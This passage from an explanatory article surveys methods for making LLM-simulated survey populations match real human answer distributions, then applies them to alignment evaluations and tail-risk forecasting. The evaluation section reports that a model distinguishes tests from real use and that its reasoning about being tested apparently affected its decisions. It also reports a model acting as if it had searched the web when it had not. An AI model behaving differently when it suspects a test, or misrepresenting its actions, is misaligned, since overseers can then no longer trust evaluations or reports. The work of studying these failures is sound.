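| Model | General Social Survey, before | World Values Survey, before | Election Studies, before | All three, after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
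| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

The full training sets had 1.5 to 4.7 million examples, but about 3,000 were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Smaller sets could make results worse. For example, Qwen3.5 2B started at 0.99 on the General Social Survey and rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

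A model can have a ratio of 1 and still favour the wrong answers, but here the models' distributions also moved closer to the human ones. The median total variation distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey, to between 0.06 and 0.11. The human answers used for comparison included some that the models had trained on. Against respondents whose answers weren't used to train the models or monitor their training, the median ratios were still close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08. However, the questions and groups were the same in training and testing, so the experiment provides little evidence about new questions.

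### Errors in both directions

Fine-tuning can also correct excessive variety. When the same four models wrote solutions to programming-contest problems, both Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers. Training on accepted human solutions raised their similarity ratios from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00, while Gemma 3 4B's ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97. These figures cover only valid Python outputs, which made up just 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs before training.

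Skobelev and colleagues explain why a model trained on limited data can give answers that are too uniform or too varied. Suppose the real split is 50/50, and small samples lead half of the trained models to 60/40 and the other half to 40/60. The models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%, so random error reduces variety. Now suppose the real split is 90/10, and a model that started at 50/50 has only reached 70/30. Two of its answers match 58% of the time, against 82% for people, so it is too varied.

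They also prove a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(*p*) − C(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

C is the chance that two answers match, *p* is the real distribution of human answers and *q* is the model's. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is how much more surprising real answers are, on average, to someone who expects them to follow *q* instead of *p*. The model's chance of a match differs from the human one by at most the square root of KL(*p* ‖ *q*). If KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

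Fine-tuning on real answers directly reduces this quantity, so a model that gets close enough to the target can't remain much too repetitive or much too varied. With reward training, even the best possible result may be concentrated on a few answers, however much data the developers collect.

The limit is loose. If the real split is 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10, the extra surprise is 0.31, which allows a gap of up to 0.56, while the actual gap is 0.30. For long texts the limit usually doesn't help, because the extra surprise adds up over the tokens, and once the total reaches 1 the formula allows any gap.

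### Training on shares instead of single answers

When a survey reports what share of each group chose each answer, developers can train a model on those shares directly. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for this purpose, a dataset with 3,229 questions and the answers of 22 American subpopulations. Their method adjusts the model until its probabilities for the option labels match each group's shares. Training on individual answers would ideally give the same result, but here each example carries the information of a whole group.

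Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, raise an awkward question about such methods. Someone who has a real sample to train on could simply report that sample. They therefore drew small samples from five large surveys and measured how far each method's result was from the full survey, using the Wasserstein distance:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
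|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The small real sample, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Training on shares, as Suh and colleagues do | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Training on shares removes most of the untrained model's error, but hardly improves on the sample itself, and with Llama it does slightly worse. Distribution shift alignment, the authors' own method, adds a second stage:

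1. Train the model on each group's shares, as before.
2. Estimate how a change in one characteristic, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, shifts the answers. The estimate pools all pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic.
3. Apply this shift to the model's prediction for the larger group of a pair, which gives a target for the smaller one.
4. Train the model's prediction for the smaller group towards that target.

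Small groups benefit most, because their own shares are noisy while the shift is estimated from many groups. Huang and colleagues report that the method needs 53% to 69% less real data for similar accuracy, so a survey of 1,000 people could shrink to about 310 to 470. The method assumes that a characteristic has the same effect in every group. If city life made young people more favourable to a policy and older people less so, the pooled shift would be wrong for both.

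Researchers who have only summary statistics can create virtual participants that match them, then train a model on those participants' answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, did this for 63 social science experiments, matching the published means, standard deviations and effects. They then tested the trained model, Chiron, on 15 other experiments. They measured effect sizes as differences between means divided by the standard deviation, so a model with a quarter of the human standard deviation would exaggerate a correct difference fourfold. Across 25 effects from eight of the test experiments, Chiron's average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for frontier models. However, published means and standard deviations don't determine the exact shape of a distribution or most of the relationships between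 answers.

If the training objective rewards each answer in proportion to how many people gave it, a model scores highest by always giving the most common answer, as it would if it were rewarded for correct guesses. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this proportional reward on Qwen 3.5 9B, and the spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human standard deviation to 21%.

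### Ten people and one dissenter

Users of closed models often can't train them this way, and may know nothing about the population beyond a published total. Suppose ten simulated people answer a question, nine with yes and one with no, and the real split is 60/40. Reweighting gives each person a weight equal to the real share of their answer divided by its simulated share:

| Answer | People | Weight of each | Weighted total |
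|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 6 |
| No | 1 | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 | 4 |

The total is now right, but one person still represents the whole minority. If that person is a retired nurse who rents her flat, 40% of the weighted population consists of retired nurses who rent. Her answers are the only data for any further question about the people who said no.

Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100/20, or 5, so the ten people count for about as much as five equally weighted ones. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) limits extreme weights when it reweights simulated decisions in games. It keeps every weight between 0.25 and 4 and the effective sample size at no less than half the number of observations.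 The ten people just meet both requirements, with a largest weight of 4 and an effective sample size of 5. With 99 yeses and one no, the person who said no would need a weight of 40.

Pollsters also use weights, but to correct a different error. *Raking*, a common method, changes the weights as little as possible while making the sample match the census on characteristics such as age and education. As *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) points out, pollsters set these weights without looking at the survey answers. Raking can correct a sample with too few young people. A simulated population usually has the right number of young people already, because the user wrote the personas. Its errors are in the personas' answers. Weighting on those answers guarantees that the total is right, so the match isn't evidence that the simulation is good.

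If all ten people say yes, no reweighting can produce four noes. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) states more generally that a raked estimate always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes in the sample. Weights therefore can't restore tail outcomes that are missing from a simulation.

### Moving answers instead of weighting people

Remapping changes some of the answers. In the example, a program would turn three of the nine yeses into noes. It would work just as well if all ten people had said yes.

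For answers on a scale, the program can use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the smallest average change per answer (the Wasserstein distance). *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* gives an example with three options. The simulated people split evenly between 1 and 2, while 25% of real people choose 1, 25% choose 2 and 50% choose 3. The program moves half of the answers at 1 up to 2 and all the answers at 2 up to 3. Half of the simulated people now choose an option that none of them chose before, but the order of the people stays the same. If the options have no order, as in a list of parties, the program instead changes as few answers as possible.

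Transport can also help set weights. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) first keeps the personas whose answers are relatively more common among real people than among the generated personas. It then uses transport to decide how often to draw each one. Neither step changes the personas' answers, so the method can't add an answer that none of them gave.

The weakness of remapping is that the program has to choose whose answers to change. If it has only ten yeses to go on, it must choose at random, and the people switched to no keep all their other answers, which came from people who would have said yes. If the model's probabilities are available, the program can switch those who were closest to saying no.

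A more thorough approach is to build the population to fit the totals from the start. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) does this with a constraint solver, which takes published percentages and a set of rules, such as that no child is retired. The solver creates people in batches and keeps the counts as close to the percentages as the rules allow, without using any individual records. A language model can then answer questions as these people.

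In Petit and Pachot's test, estimates of a vote were almost exact once the shares for both age and location were right. But age and location were unrelated, and each person's vote depended on a simple average of their effects. Only the separate totals for age and location could affect the result, so the test couldn't detect wrong combinations of the two. Where a combination is known, such as occupation by sex, the solver can match it. Otherwise, they write, the user has to state an assumption, for instance that the characteristics are independent. The Korean personas show how assuming independence can misrepresent young men's military service.

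### Right totals, wrong respondents

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* measured how much remapping helps with combinations of answers. Six models answered 100 questions from each of two American surveys. The researchers matched each real respondent to the simulated one with the most similar set of answers. They found the distance within which 95% of real respondents had their match, then divided it by the equivalent distance between two samples of real people. A second human sample therefore scores 1, and higher scores mean that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

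| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with every question remapped to the real shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After remapping, the models did only slightly better than a program that draws every answer independently. The copula, which also uses the correlations between real answers, did much better. Generating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three models without remapping still scored 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the independent draws had reached 1.00.

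### Correcting an estimate with a few real people

A user who needs only an average can leave the simulated people as they are and correct the figure. Rectification works as follows:

1. Simulate a large population, say 10,000 people, of whom 85% answer yes.
2. Interview 100 real people, of whom 60 say yes.
3. Simulate the same 100 people from their descriptions. Suppose 88 of them say yes, so the average error is −28 percentage points.
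4. Add this error to the first figure, which gives 57%.

The result differs from the 60% among the real people because it allows for differences in make-up between the 100 and the 10,000. A more general version multiplies every simulated answer by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = average of λ*ŷ* over the simulated population + average of (*y* − λ*ŷ*) over the real sample

Here *y* is a real answer and *ŷ* is the simulated answer for the same person. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the real answers.

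Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on daily calorie intake and two opinion questions. Without correction, the average error was 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the simulated answers. With 100 real answers and the best λ for each case, it fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the real answers. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the simulation contributed little. Adding it made the 100 real answers as informative as 101 to 107, and 114 in the best single case. With λ fixed at 1, they were only as informative as 57 to 68, so using the real answers alone would have been better.

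The arithmetic of best guesses suggests a reason. For the 600 and 400 people with a 70% and a 40% chance of yes, the answers have a variance of 0.244. If the simulation predicts the expected values of 0.7 and 0.4, its errors have a variance of 0.222, and 100 real answers combined with the simulation give as precise an estimate as about 110 would alone. If it gives random draws, the error variance doubles to 0.444, and with λ at 1 the 100 answers are equivalent to only about 55. Rectification therefore works better with best guesses than with random draws.

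The correction also doesn't fix the simulated individuals' answers, as Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting 0.28 from every simulated answer would turn ones and zeros into 0.72 and −0.28. The same method can correct the share of people above a cut-off, since a share is an average of ones and zeros, but each new figure needs its own real answers. A more accurate overall average also doesn't guarantee more accurate figures for each group. In the calorie data, the error fell in six of the seven groups that the researchers report, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

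Someone who can collect 1,000 real answers has to divide them between fine-tuning and the correction, because a model's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. In the calorie data, the error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction.

### Old targets, missing targets and new questions

All these methods pull the simulation towards the data, even where the data no longer apply. If support for a policy was 60% in the last survey and has since dropped to 50%, a population matched perfectly to that survey overstates support by 10 points.

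There is no known distribution of future outcomes to match. A planner can match past frequencies, such as how often recessions occurred, but this assumes that the coming years will resemble the past. Rectification isn't possible either, because nobody can interview a sample of people from 2035. Skobelev and colleagues stated the decade in many of their prompts but didn't test the models on a decade missing from the training data.

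New questions are an intermediate case, and the evidence on them is mixed. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on part of the World Values Survey and tested it on unseen questions. Training on shares reduced the error from 0.088 to 0.062, and a second stage, distribution shift alignment, reduced it to 0.051. When the populations were also new, the error fell from 0.101 to 0.073 and then to 0.069, so the second stage added little.

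Ziaei trained models on 15 questions from the same survey and tested them on six others. Training Tulu 3 70B with direct preference optimisation raised its share of correct answers from 50% to 58%, but reduced the spread of its answers from 64% to 50% of the human standard deviation. The spread was 11% for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for five Western countries. All 1,544 simulated respondents chose "never" when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, although people in Kenya gave an average answer of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sampling at a temperature of 1 barely changed the overall spread.

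This doesn't contradict the results on collision ratios, because preference optimisation has a different objective from imitating real answers. Ziaei also trained a smaller model by plain imitation, and its spread fell only from 73% to 68%. That figure comes from greedy decoding, which would hide any variety in the probabilities, and the temperature test didn't include that model.

Transfer can fail badly when the new question is of a different kind. Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SubPOP's multiple-choice opinion data, and its estimate of average calorie intake was off by 181%, a larger error than the same kind of simulation made without fine-tuning. Data about people's behaviour elsewhere may not help much either. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), personas derived from film reviews, shopping histories or other surveys rarely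 did better than naming one demographic characteristic, largely because the people they were based on differed from the survey's respondents. Personas built from earlier answers to the same survey were better at predicting the remaining answers, and improved with more earlier answers.

The choice between sampling, ensembling and matching therefore depends first on which real data exist:

| Remedy | Real data needed | What it restores | What it leaves wrong |
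|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | None | The variety in the model's own probabilities | Wrong probabilities, and links between answers drawn separately |
| Ensembling by averaging | None | Accuracy of a single estimate, where errors differ | Errors the models share; it also removes real spread |
| Ensembling by pooling | None, unless real data set the weights | Differences between models, prompts or personas | How common each answer is |
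| Matching by fine-tuning | Thousands of answers, or shares for many groups | The distribution of answers to the trained questions | Combinations of answers it wasn't trained on; new questions are uncertain |
| Matching by reweighting | Published totals | The totals, if every answer occurs | Missing answers, and minorities that rest on a few people |
| Matching by remapping | Published totals | The totals, including answers the model never gave | Who gives which answer, and how answers combine |
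| Matching by rectification | About 100 real answers for each figure | One average or share | The simulated people themselves |

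## What this means for alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime or is honest about what it has done. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, so they need to know about rare failures, which typical outputs tend to leave out. Testers can miss these failures if they take a single answer to each question, let a model write the scenarios or play the users, or ask simulated experts how large a risk is.

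### One answer per question

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>) of finding nothing, so a clean result hardly distinguishes this model from a harmless one. After release, ten million conversations would contain about 1,000 harmful cases.

Repeating a test at a temperature of 0 normally won't reveal an answer that has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Rios-Sialer observes that most research on language models looks only at the single output produced at this setting or at a few samples.

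Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this matters. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
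|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column doesn't show how often the models give harmful answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting in that column, although almost everyone who asks once will get a safe answer. The judge was another language model, and its mistakes also add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a perfectly safe model would score 63%. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags safe answers less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

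More samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples.

Repeated testing exposes ordinary mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy questions in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions. The exam probably overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

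A steady score can also hide a change in how diverse a model's answers are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Developers can't run billions of test conversations, but they can learn more from each question than whether one answer was harmful. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the starting point is the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. The method has four steps:

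1. Measure this probability, *p*, for every test query. If the behaviour is one fixed piece of text, *p* is the product of its token probabilities, so no sampling is necessary.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

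Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line at the top of many distributions. Suppose 1 in 100 test queries has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful text, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the chance has halved from eight to four, and on a straight line it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries. We should expect one query with a chance of about 1 in 100 among 10,000 queries, and one with a chance of about 1 in 10 among 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer.

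Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk, which is the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

This can be high even if every single *p* is low.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the method underestimated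 the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

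The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who learn from failed attempts break this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for a model. The line also depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a different forecast. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six.

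Later methods make small probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then multiply each answer's count by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

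The same study shows why testing one wording per request is not enough. The researchers had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the rewording most likely to produce one. Testing only the original wording would have missed this, no matter how many samples the test used.

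*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method works in stages. For example, it might find the worst tenth of the answers, search near the prompts that caused them, find the worst tenth again, and repeat this once more. Three stages correspond to a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. But a program builds the prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

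For everyday monitoring, even a few repeats of every question may cost too much. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a model to read one run of a reasoning model and predict how likely it was to give the same answer again. Its predictions were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Such a model could help flag unstable answers, but its training data came from only ten runs per question, too few to teach it anything about behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs.

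### Scenarios and users that a model wrote

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the same model wrote both the test queries and the larger set that represented real use. The results therefore show that the forecasts work for more queries of the same kind, but not that they work for queries from real users.

A test with too few unusual users can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 1% of real users write in an unusual way, for instance because they are confused or in distress. A model gives harmful answers to 5% of them and to 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, so the overall rate is about 6 in 10,000. If only 0.1% of the simulated users are unusual, the test will find a rate of about 1.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate.

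In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers avoided simulated users by starting from real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next answer, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

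The researchers also tested how easily a model can tell a test from real use. GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and labelled 98.9% to 100% of each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

There is some evidence that thoughts about being tested affect a model's behaviour. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. However, this evidence relies on what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, and the tests and conversations involved different tasks. We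 therefore can't tell from this comparison how much its behaviour would change if the same task looked more realistic.

Simulations based on real conversations gave useful but uneven forecasts. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was closer for 8 of 11.

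Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Differences between the test environment and the real one explained most of the largest errors, while using older conversations mattered less.

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which read files and run programs. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the results of the model's actions. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator could consult the original code and records of earlier results. Random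 guessing would give 50%. Since the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, a different judge might still tell the two apart.

Outside testers rarely have access to recent private conversations. Older public chats are a weak substitute, but better than nothing. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

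### Risk estimates from simulated experts

Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't show how much harm would follow, so risk analysts often ask experts to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The researchers needed thousands of estimates to project how these figures would change as AI became more capable. Nine human experts covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of five different experts, made estimates for all nine models.

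For the probabilities in the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never off by more than 15%. Agreement was much worse for quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, such errors compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher than the simulated ones, and the largest gap was more than tenfold.

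The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. This may partly reflect real agreement, but five personas of one model can also share the same errors. The human experts' estimates had heavier tails for more capable AI, meaning a growing chance of very large losses, but the simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

Losing the tails of a distribution can also lower its average. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $100,000 and the tenth costs $5 million. The average is $590,000, but a narrow range around the usual cost gives an average of about $100,000. In two of the scenarios that only simulated experts had estimated, the expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their often replacing the wide, skewed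 ranges in the original data with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

The human estimates could also be wrong, since they come from only nine people and nobody can yet check their predictions about future AI. Even so, a decision-maker who saw only the close match on probabilities would trust the simulated totals far too much, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

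### What an evaluation report should state

These results suggest five things that readers need to know about a safety test:

- The decoding settings, and whether they match those of the released product.
- The number of different scenarios and the number of draws from each. Suppose 1% of scenarios always cause a failure and the rest never do. A test of ten scenarios with 100 draws each has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 1,000 different scenarios with one draw each would almost certainly find it.
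- Which real uses the scenarios cover. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers, developers who use the model through their own programs, and conversations with attached files.
- An upper limit for failures that didn't occur, along with the judge's error rate. The 0.3% limit for 1,000 draws without a failure, for example, still allows 30,000 failures in ten million conversations.
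- A comparison with real data. After release, developers can publish the predicted and observed rates next to the simple forecast of no change. If simulated experts supplied the estimates, the report should compare their averages, disagreements and extreme values with those of human experts.

### When to test extremes on purpose

A representative sample will probably miss a rare catastrophic failure. If the failure occurs in one of every ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. To find such failures, testers should choose scenarios that are likely to cause harm. This also makes sense when attackers will choose their own prompts, or when a model has new abilities that people couldn't use in earlier conversations.

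Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. The same limit applies to the poor forecasts from the difficult prompts.

Testers can sometimes combine the two approaches by including extra risky cases and correcting for their real frequency. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a dangerous topic, and a test samples 500 of those conversations and 500 others. If 25 of the 500 on the dangerous topic go wrong, the topic adds 5% of 1%, or 0.05 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of containing no such failure. But if none of the other 500 goes wrong, the failure rate in the remaining 99% of conversations could still be as high as 0.6%, so testers would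 need many more ordinary conversations to show that the overall rate is low.
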